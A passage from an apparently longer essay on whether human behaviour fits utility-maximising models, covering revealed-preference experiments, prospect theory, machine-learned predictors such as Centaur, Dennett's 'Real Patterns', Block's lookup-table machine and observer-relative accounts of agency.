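Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test of this kind on 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, and the prices of blue and red points changed each round. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

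Suppose a participant has a budget of 100 in each of two rounds and makes these choices:

| | Price of a blue point | Price of a red point | What she chooses | Cost of her choice from the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 blue, 40 red | 65 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 1 | 45 blue, 10 red | 80 |

In round 1, she could have bought 45 blue and 10 red points and had 35 left over. If she picks what she ranks highest and prefers more points to fewer, she must rank 20 blue and 40 red above 45 blue and 10 red, but her choice in round 2 implies the opposite.

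The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts, however many choices they involve. Someone reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if she chooses A when B costs no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. The axiom requires that she then never choose B when A costs less. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets like these satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits them all.

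Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far someone is from passing. We shrink every budget by the same percentage when working out what she could have afforded, until the conflicts disappear. In the example, they disappear when the budgets fall just below 80. She could then no longer have afforded 20 blue and 40 red points in round 2, so her choice in that round no longer shows that she ranks that combination lower. Her score is therefore 0.80, where 1 is perfect consistency. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret a score below 1 as a sign that the person wastes money, spending more than she needs to reach her target level of utility.

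The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on every budget line. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and every one of them violated the axiom. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, which only about 5% of the random choosers did, so most of these adults were clearly choosing in a more orderly way than at random. But only 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists use for calling someone a utility maximiser, and 22.8% had no violations.

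Consistent choices can still be foolish. Someone who puts all her points into the blue account every time scores a perfect 1, but she often pays more for blue points when red ones are just as likely to count. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the colours swapped, and scored the two sets together. The average fell to 0.733. (We can't compare this with the random choosers' 0.659, which came from 25 choices each, because a list of 50 leaves more room for conflict.)

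They also found that participants whose scores were one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. This suggests that the score measures an ability that matters outside the experiment. But *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports no correlation between people's scores in experiments and scores calculated from their supermarket purchases, although scores from different experiments were moderately correlated. Supermarket records are a messier test, since people may be shopping for a whole family. Even so, it is too early to assume that people who are consistent in one kind of decision will be consistent in others.

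### Sure things and selling prices

All 25 rounds asked the same kind of question in the same way. Other experiments have found failures by changing the question.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of it in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using imaginary sums in Israeli pounds:

| | Option | Share who chose it |
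|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |

No utility function can make both popular answers maximise expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the popular first choice requires:

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400), and so 0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500)

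The popular second choice requires 0.33 × U(2,500) to be greater than 0.34 × U(2,400). Yet 61% of the respondents gave both popular answers.

The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from each, so these people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. They may still have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory accommodates their answers by replacing probabilities with weights, so that going from a 99% chance of winning something to certainty counts for more than going from 33% to 34%. Someone with stable weights and a stable utility function has stable preferences, so the Allais choices are evidence against expected utility but not against preferences in general. Expected utility might also be saved by treating "nothing, when I could have had 2,400 for certain" as a separate outcome, though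 this raises the usual worry about how finely outcomes may be split.

Preference reversals are harder to repair. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered them around 1970, and in 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who were sceptical, repeated the experiment with real money. One of their pairs of bets was:

- Safer bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
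- Riskier bet: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. People who chose the safer bet in a pair like this still set a higher selling price on the riskier one about 70% of the time. Those who chose the riskier bet set a higher price on the safer one only about 13% of the time, so carelessness can't explain the pattern.

Probability weights don't explain these reversals, because in prospect theory each bet has one value, which should determine both the choice and the price. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the cause by also letting people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences. In about two thirds, people had priced the riskier bet above a sum of cash they would choose over it. Being asked for a price seems to draw people's attention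 to the $16.

The general difficulty, according to Choi and colleagues, is that a person's utility may depend on something besides the outcomes, such as a reference point that she compares them with. If the reference point stays fixed, her choices still satisfy GARP. If it moves, she can reverse her preferences. We could say that she has one ranking for choosing and another for pricing, and this would predict her answers quite well. But we would then be giving up the assumption that she has a ranking of the bets themselves, which was supposed to let us predict one answer from the other.

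### How complete are the models?

These failures show that the models are wrong somewhere, but not how badly they predict. When 179 Zurich students valued a lottery that pays 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing, their average answer was 15.16 francs, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 20. Any theory that predicts the same value for everybody can at best predict the average, and will still be wrong about most of the students.

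Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure how much of the achievable improvement a theory delivers:

completeness = (baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − lowest achievable error)

They fitted each theory to some of the students' answers and tested it on the rest. Their baseline was each lottery's expected value, meaning the average amount of money it pays. These are the average squared errors for 50 lotteries:

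| Prediction | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, predicts people's choices almost as well as any theory could without further information, such as who is answering.

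The low score of 11% for expected utility depends heavily on the baseline, which predicts that people value a lottery at its expected value. That is already a simple preference model, in which people care only about the average amount of money. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead used the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline, and looked only at the 25 lotteries in which people could gain money. Expected value then scored 49%, expected utility 62% and cumulative prospect theory 97%. With expected value as the baseline, Einsiedler's prediction errors give expected utility a score of only about 24%. Most of the apparent difference between the two papers therefore comes from their choice of baseline.

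A flexible theory might also score well because researchers fitted it to the data. Einsiedler checked this by using parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting the theories to the Zurich students. On average, cumulative prospect theory scored 64% and expected utility 52%. With values drawn at random from the range each theory allows, both did worse than guessing the midpoint. The equations alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, and most of the restriction comes from the parameter values researchers have settled on. As with the twitching robot, the claim that people maximise something predicts very little unless it specifies what they maximise.

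For each of the 179 students, Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, chose as best the model that gave the shortest description of the student's answers. The method penalises models that could have fitted many different sets of answers. The best model for 86 students took money at face value and used a single number for how strongly the student distorts probabilities. A version with two such numbers was best for 56. Expected utility was best for only 11 and expected value for 9.

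When Cueva instead selected models by how well they predicted answers held back from the fitting, the most elaborate version of prospect theory was selected for 78 students, more than any other model. The right amount of detail evidently depends on how we penalise flexibility. Expected utility did badly by either method, and the second selected it for only 7 students.

### Accuracy, simplicity and transfer

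With enough data, machine learning can search for better theories than people have thought of. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles in almost 10,000 different problems. They trained neural networks to find the best theory of each kind, and counted how often it predicted the option that most people chose:

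| Theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best utility function the network could find | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with the best utility function and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility functions and two sets of weights | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

Expected utility looks much better here than it did on the Zurich lotteries, partly because this test only requires predicting which of two options is more popular. A rough model can often get that right.

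Predictions improved most when models let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. This is a problem for preference models, because someone with a fixed ranking should value a gamble the same way whatever she compares it with. The mixture model gives up the fixed ranking, but people can still understand it. It switches between familiar kinds of utility function and probability weights depending on the features of both gambles. It also has a separate treatment for problems in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, because people sometimes still choose the worse gamble.

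Still, a fixed ranking with a good utility function came within three and a half percentage points of the unrestricted network's accuracy. The extra accuracy also required a lot of data. Peterson and colleagues found that theories devised by people usually predicted better than machine-learned ones when both had only as much data as earlier experiments provided.

The older theories also seem to predict better in unfamiliar settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with "black box" algorithms, which learn to predict without any theory of choice. The algorithms usually predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, but the economic models did better when the test data came from a different one. The paper's explanation is that the algorithms hadn't learned the structure that different domains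 share. They might learn it from more varied training data, so the economic models' advantage may not last.

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) used far more varied data. The researchers took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They did not give it a utility function. The resulting model predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did, and it continued to predict well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

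Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Critics think this confuses predicting behaviour with explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a match in behaviour as a sign that the model works like a mind. The criticism seems logically sound, and it applies equally to utility functions, which can predict what someone buys even if she never consults a ranking of her options.

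For someone who only wants predictions, the best model depends on the task. Expected utility needs one fitted number for the Zurich lotteries and cumulative prospect theory needs four, so a person can work out what either predicts and see why. Centaur is the better choice for forecasting the results of a new psychology experiment if only accuracy matters.

### Orderly markets without orderly people

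Some of the best-known successes of preference models are in predicting market totals and prices rather than individual choices. These successes are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem.

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random can still buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose thousands of shoppers each have 100 to spend on bread and cheese, which both cost 1 per unit. Each shopper picks a random point on her budget line, so on average they buy 50 units of each. The price of bread then doubles, and each shopper receives an extra 50, enough to afford the old average purchase. The most bread anyone can now buy is 75 units, so average bread purchases fall to 37.5 units.

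Demand for bread has fallen by a quarter, although the shoppers choose at random and have no preferences. The higher price ruled out many of the bread-heavy purchases they could have made. The same random choosers were the baseline for the Dutch experiment, where every one of them violated GARP. One of Sotala's critics defended utility functions on the grounds that demand falls when prices rise, but this is therefore poor evidence that individual shoppers maximise anything.

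In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which traders made random offers. Each buyer had a maximum value for a unit of the good and each seller had a cost, and the rules stopped them from trading at a loss. These markets achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as markets of human traders. Without the rule against losses, random traders did considerably worse.

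The rule against trading at a loss partly replaces preferences, because it already keeps traders from choosing the worst options. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' prices settle near the level economic theory predicts only when supply and demand curves are roughly symmetrical. Human traders' prices settle near that level in a wider range of markets. So people contribute something to the outcome, but an economist can't find out how much by checking that a market is efficient.

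### Kasparov on and off the chessboard

A commenter on an online forum described utility theory as a way of dividing a complicated agent into a simple list of values and some complex machinery for achieving them. If we don't know how that machinery works, we can put the values into our own equivalent to predict what the agent will do. He thought this worked for the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov when he was playing chess, but not in the rest of his life.

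Chess suits the model unusually well. Everyone knows what Kasparov wants, the rules define his options, and a strong chess program can substitute for his reasoning. Experiments with simpler games suggest that such conditions matter. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people play unfamiliar games with three options. Their model always predicted the option that pays best on average against an opponent who chooses at random. In games where this option was much better than the next best, the prediction was 97% complete. In a broader set of games, where no option was always worse than another, it was 68% complete.

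Some of the remaining behaviour in games is predictable too. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues studied more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. Their neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

Knowing people's goal sometimes doesn't help predict what they do. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, and told them that they would be paid only if a computer couldn't tell that a human had produced the sequences. Someone who achieved this goal perfectly would be equally likely to write heads or tails next, whatever came before. The study used that prediction as its baseline, so it scores 0%. People were predictable only because they fell short of the goal by switching between heads and tails too often, and the best model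 of these mistakes captured 24% of the predictable variation.

Nobody has a list of Kasparov's options away from the chessboard, or a short statement of what he wants. If he turns down an invitation to speak in Madrid, we can add a dislike of Madrid to his utility function. If he then accepts an invitation to a dinner there, we can add a fondness for the host. The commenter compared such additions to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models to match the planets' observed paths. Each addition accounts for something Kasparov has already done but doesn't help us predict what he will do next.

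Another commenter objected that simple maximising principles can explain a great deal, citing genes that spread through a population and physical systems that move towards maximum entropy. But these principles work best for large numbers of organisms or molecules, much as Becker's law of demand works for large numbers of shoppers, so their success doesn't show that a short list of values will predict what one man does in a week.

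The original commenter was nevertheless too pessimistic about how well preferences predict behaviour outside chess. Kasparov retired from professional play in 2005 and became a prominent opponent of Vladimir Putin. Anyone who knew that he wanted Putin out of power could have predicted that he would join protests, help to organise the opposition and criticise Russian elections, among other things. Unlike the dislike of Madrid, this preference predicts acts that nobody had in mind when they ascribed it to him, although it doesn't predict unrelated choices such as where he will have dinner.

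## Agents as real patterns in behaviour

Predictions like the ones about Kasparov's politics don't keep succeeding by luck. As Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991), they succeed because there is some order in what people do, and words such as "believes" and "wants" describe that order. His argument has three steps:

1. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list.
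2. Describing people by their beliefs and wants shortens the description of what they do.
3. The patterns that such descriptions pick out are therefore real.

If the argument works, it gives a reason to move from "this description is useful" to "this description is true of something".

Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, though nobody could find it by sawing the chair open. One critic replied that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett thought the general question of whether abstract points exist was irrelevant. He defined his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity does, but it is useless. A centre of gravity is worth taking seriously because it helps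 us describe real forces. The first step of the argument is an attempt to make this kind of difference between abstractions precise.

### Bar codes with noise

Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, his program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also switched the colour of some dots at random. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest frame and invisible in the noisiest.

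To send a frame exactly, someone can either give the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule and a list of exceptions. The table shows the fewest bits the list needs on average. The rule adds a few dozen more.

| Share of dots switched | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for every dot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
| 50% | 900 | 900 |

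When half the dots are wrong, stating the rule only makes the message slightly longer. The bars are therefore not a pattern in that frame by Dennett's definition, although the same program printed it.

The shorter description has to exist, but nobody needs to have found it. If we translated one of the clearer frames into a string of letters and digits, most people would see no order in it, but the order would still be there. Naming the six frames A to F and sending a single letter doesn't count as a shorter description under this definition, because a code with a name for every possible frame would need names up to 900 bits long.

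A list of random-looking numbers generated by a short program is also a real pattern in this sense, because the program is shorter than the list. But no description of the program's goals would shorten the list, so the pattern isn't an agent's. The second step of Dennett's argument therefore needs evidence for each system.

### Two bettors

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar-code rule and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a much more complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time.

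Suppose Jones's rule fails a third of the time and both men bet a dollar at even odds. Jones makes about 33 cents per bet and Brown makes 90. Brown's pattern captures more of the data, but if he needs three times as long to work out each prediction, Jones earns a dollar in the time that Brown earns 90 cents. Dennett counts both patterns as real, because neither man could keep winning if his pattern were an illusion.

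He thinks science makes the same trade. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most purposes, and economists assume perfectly rational traders with perfect information. On his view, a preference-maximising model can often be wrong and still describe something real, provided its users allow for the errors when they bet.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's next example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, the grid world in which McCarthy had imagined robots. Each cell has eight neighbours, which determine its state at the next tick. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off.

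This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, with nothing hidden or left to chance. Cells never move, but a group of five cells called a glider reappears one step along the diagonal every four ticks, and an arrangement called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who thinks in gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without calculating every cell, though stray debris will sometimes make her predictions wrong.

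A computer built from gliders and eaters could in principle play chess. By one estimate, such a machine would need about ten trillion cells if it could also copy itself. At a millimetre each, the cells would fill a screen three kilometres across. Someone who didn't know what it was would see a haze of dots. An observer who knew it was playing chess could ignore the dots, work out the best move for White and predict which stream of gliders would come next. To make the same prediction from the rule alone, she would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

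Like McCarthy's robots, this observer needs a shortcut even though she knows the rule. The agent description can't be a placeholder for an undiscovered component of the grid, because there isn't one.

### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if some observers could predict people without attributing beliefs to them. Martians, for example, might calculate the path of every particle on Earth and predict the closing price of the stock market days ahead without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. They would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. If we count as having beliefs only because beliefs help to predict us, then it seems that we have them only for observers as limited as ourselves.

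Dennett answers, in a passage of *True Believers* reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that the Martians would be missing something. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers on the phone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. A Martian who doesn't notice this doesn't understand the market, just as someone who thinks only one particular spark plug could fire an engine doesn't understand engines.

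In the second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict events. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, and they hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She then tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as the braking that avoids a collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

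A single dinner prediction shows only that the human's method is convenient, since the Martian predicts the same car and doesn't mind the extra work. But if he repeats his calculation a thousand times with slightly different traffic, a car still arrives with two people and a bottle in most of the runs, though the routes and near misses vary. He has then discovered from physics alone that the result depends very little on the traffic, which would be true even if no human had ever thought of the idea of wanting.

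Other small changes would make a large difference. If the boss had heard on the way that his child was ill, he would probably have gone home. To say in general which changes matter, the Martian would have to group events by what people learn from them and what those people are trying to do. Dennett makes a similar point about a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour matters less than what passers-by take it to mean.

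The reply therefore shows that the intentional stance is more than a convenience, since which changes alter the outcome doesn't depend on who is watching. Dennett also claimed that the patterns can be described only from this stance, but the examples show only that the Martian must group events in some suitable way, and a vocabulary very different from ours might do that equally well. "He means to bring the boss home" is also much less specific than a complete ranking of possible evenings. Expected utility was rarely the shortest description of the Zurich students' answers about lotteries, but it may often have been shorter than a list of those answers, and Dennett's definition requires only that.

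### Four other views of the pattern

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and wants are real only if they are structures in the brain, written in an internal "language of thought", as well as patterns in behaviour. On this view, everyday psychology is an imperfect description of an orderly process, just as the noisy frames are an imperfect record of a program that prints perfect bars.

Dennett replied with a second set of frames. He scattered dots around five centres, so that each bar was dense in the middle and faded at the sides. Then he repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step printed a sharp bar. Orderly behaviour could similarly come from a disorderly process in the brain. Natural selection gave birds wings that fit aerodynamic principles without encoding those principles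 anywhere in the bird, and it might likewise have given people roughly consistent habits of choice. This removes Fodor's argument that only an orderly inner process could explain orderly behaviour, but it doesn't refute his claim, which depends on evidence about the brain.

The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and wants altogether. Dennett called this a hunch. Neuroscience will certainly explain some of what everyday psychology treats as noise, but a description that tracks every neuron may be so long that hardly anybody would use it.

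Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this understates Churchland's case. Churchland's ideal is a complete account, and someone who holds that ideal doesn't care how much effort a shorter description saves. We could work out that a woman is sitting in the kitchen from a record of every particle in the house, but we couldn't recover the particles from "she is sitting in the kitchen". Champagne replies on Dennett's behalf that all science loses detail in this way. Newton's laws summarise the positions of the planets by leaving out almost everything else about them, and a ban on such summaries would end neuroscience too. This seems to answer the demand for completeness, but Churchland's prediction could still come true if neuroscience found a description of people that was both short and more accurate.

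Richard Rorty doubted that any kind of realism explains why everyday psychology works. As Dennett reconstructs his view, its apparent success may come from people encouraging each other to see it as successful. Dennett compares this with navigation, where a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current sea chart than with a road map of Kansas. The obvious explanation is that the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrology also has many satisfied users, but people have grown rich only by selling its patterns, not by betting on them. The experiments with gambles support Dennett, because a fixed utility function usually predicted the more popular option, and the people choosing had no chance to endorse the model's predictions.

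### Ella

Donald Davidson's view was the closest to Dennett's. He accepted that two people could describe the same person's beliefs and wants differently and both be right, and he compared this to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius, and having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real.

Dennett thought the comparison made the differences look too harmless, because two temperature scales never lead to different predictions. He imagined Jones and Brown each interpreting a woman called Ella well. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and predict her behaviour about equally well. But Brown predicts that she will decide to take her own life, and Jones predicts that she won't.

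If she does, Dennett argues, it doesn't follow that Brown was right about her all along. Brown has made mistakes too, such as wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster, and he treated them as noise. Jones may treat this mistake the same way, terrible as it is, if his record is otherwise as good as Brown's and neither man can find any order in his failures that would let him improve. Just before the act, evidence in Ella's brain would favour Brown, but neither interpretation uses such evidence. Dennett concludes that there may be two different and equally real patterns in Ella's life, with no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs and desires.

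He doesn't mean that any interpretation is as good as any other. If somebody insists that a man didn't believe his gun was loaded because he took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then needs another story to explain that mistake, we can reject the interpretation.

The case is possible, but it has a consequence that Dennett doesn't discuss. Suppose Jones and Brown each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 90 and are right about 85 of those. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right about 5, so each is right 90 times in total. A third person who knew both interpretations could bet heavily when they agreed, at odds that reflect a 94% success rate, and not bet when they disagreed. She would do better than either man. So even if nothing settles which of the two is right, each has missed something about Ella that the other has noticed.

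It may be a fact that Ella has wants of some kind, since in practice no description without them predicts her behaviour nearly as well. Even so, there may be no fact about whether she has a particular want if good interpretations disagree about it.

### Counting the bits

Dennett's test depends on how short a description could be, and no general procedure can calculate that. We can show that a pattern exists by producing a shorter description, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses a quantity that people can calculate for the models they have to hand:

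total description length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the length of the instruction to repeat and counts one bit for every wrong digit. The first three rows below are his.

| Model | Length | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
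| Copy the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The second of his three models is the best of them, but the model in the last row, which he omits, is better because the string is exactly 01101110 written twice. The omission illustrates a limit of the method, which ranks only the descriptions somebody has thought of and can therefore miss a better pattern, even an obvious one.

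Gładziejewski also holds that how much a given model compresses the data is an objective fact, while how much accuracy to give up for simplicity depends on the user's goals and limits. In humans, evolution and learning have shaped those goals and limits. He argues that the brain finds patterns in this way, by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors.

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher of science Tyler Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed records of low-level behaviour. The bar-code rule and its exceptions let us rebuild every dot, but we can't rebuild a single cell of the Game of Life from "White is trying to win the queen", which doesn't mention cells. To connect that description to the cells, the observer needs an interpretation that specifies which streams of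 gliders count as which chess moves.

If the codebook for translating physical states into chess moves can be any length, anything can be interpreted as playing chess. Someone could take a patch of flickering cells and let its state at tick 1,000 stand for a grandmaster's opening move, its state at tick 2,000 for the reply, and so on. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each entry takes about 5 bits, and a game in which each side makes 40 moves takes about 400 bits. Each further game of that length adds another 400 bits, whereas the codebook for a real chess computer stays the same length however many games it plays.

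Millhouse's remedy is to treat a pattern as less real the more complex an interpretation it needs, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his paper *Really Real Patterns* (2021). The institute's example of reading too much into data is a brain scan of a dead salmon, which researchers ran as a warning to colleagues. They found a signal in the scan that correlated with understanding other people's perspectives.

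In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, an earlier paper on when a physical object counts as running a computer, Millhouse (2018) says that his standard for a short enough interpretation is a matter of degree. He discounts the interpretation's length by the complexity of the machine, so a complicated machine may have a longer one, and he considers possible cut-off points without endorsing one. If we extend this standard to agents, the umbrella walker's three utilities meet it much better than the twitching robot's ever-growing table.

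### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that no such test can separate real patterns from unreal ones. We can split any set of measurements into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea, and someone studying one treats the others as noise. By his figures, the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins, about 150 metres higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka because the Earth's gravity is uneven, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end.

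He rejects compression as a test because the result depends on what else affects the data. The same cause might leave a clear trace in one experiment and a faint one in another, so its pattern would count as real only in the first. He rejects successful prediction because every pattern fits new data with some amount of noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, since every component of the data must have a cause in the world.

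That last step looks mistaken. If a shop takes £50 in a day, we can describe its takings as £1,050 minus £1,000, but no customer spent £1,050. We could likewise describe the heights of the sea as the digits of pi plus a remainder that subtracts them again, but the ocean only had to produce the total. The limit on noise needn't be arbitrary either, because Jones and Brown can use the point at which a rule stops beating chance.

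McAllister's objection to compression is harder to answer. When a woman with strong tastes in food joins an army that decides everything she eats, her tastes no longer shorten the description of her meals. If tastes are only patterns in what people do, hers have vanished, yet it seems more natural to say she still has them and can't act on them. A defender of real patterns has to widen the data to include what she says about the food and what she would choose on leave.

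Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, gives an independent reason to widen the data. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science because gliders show up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. Scientists usually accept that something exists when it shows up in several independent ways. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and eventually accepted them when magnetic measurements from the ocean floor supported the same conclusion. A dislike of getting wet can pass this test if it affects when someone carries an umbrella, what she will pay for a taxi and what she tells her friends. The digits of pi in the sea would fail it. McAllister also criticised this sort of test in earlier papers, but it captures much of what makes us confident about other people's preferences.

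### A machine that looks up its answers

Gładziejewski accepts that the patterns in someone's experience would be just as real if her brain were in a vat and a computer were feeding it signals. A description of those patterns fits the data equally well whatever produces the data. An example from the philosopher Ned Block raises the same issue about agents.

The example concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who consider every remark the judge could open with and write one sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the judge could say next, and so on for every conversation that could fit into an hour-long test. The replies are stored in a table, so the machine only has to look up the conversation so far and print the reply listed for it.

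Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses such cases to argue that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do while one is intelligent and the other isn't intelligent at all. The argument also applies to wants. The programmers could write the replies of somebody who loves opera. "It loves opera" would then shorten the description of what the machine says. Changing the circumstances wouldn't reveal the lookup table, because the table also contains replies to a judge who announces that the opera house has burned down. By Dennett's test, the machine's replies contain the pattern of an opera lover, although the machine only looks them up.

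Some people reply that no such machine could exist. *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes Dennett dismissing Block's table as a fantasy, and Stuart Shieber argues in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine could pass the Turing test using memorised answers. The table's size supports them. If the judge could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10^90 conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). But Block's point is about what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition.

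Another reply is that the machine's behaviour differs from a person's, since it has no replies left once the hour is over. But the programmers could have prepared for a conversation as long as a human life, and it would be odd if the machine's love of opera depended on whether they had. The love of opera seems to belong to the programmers, or to a character they made up, so the pattern in the replies doesn't settle whose want it is.

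Block's example therefore shows that a pattern in behaviour isn't enough to make something an agent with wants of its own, if we think the process behind the behaviour matters. The pattern is still good evidence about the process, because the table is too large for any real system to hold. Anything that can talk sensibly about opera for an hour, whatever the judge says, must work out its replies by a far more compact method. That method might involve ranking outcomes, but we can't tell from the replies alone.

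## Whether dependence on an observer makes agency unreal

Block's conversation machine includes people who might really love opera if we count its programmers as part of the system, but not if we count only the lookup table. Abel and colleagues argue that questions about agency always depend on arbitrary choices of this kind.

They use four conditions for being an agent, and argue that for each one an observer has to make a choice before she can check whether a system meets it.

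- Boundary: an agent is distinct from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or not, depending on what she is doing with it. For a learning program, even the best strategy can depend on how much of the program counts as the agent.
- Source of action: an agent produces its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the movement comes from the ball and its operator. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can sort such cases, but only after someone has chosen the variables.
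- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help her predict something.
- Adaptation: suppose a system follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation. Its action changes with the situation, so in one sense it adapts. But it always does the same thing in the same situation, so in another sense it doesn't.

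An agent has to meet all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on all four choices, which together make up a reference frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical. They haven't defined reference frames mathematically or proved their conclusion, though they expect both are possible.

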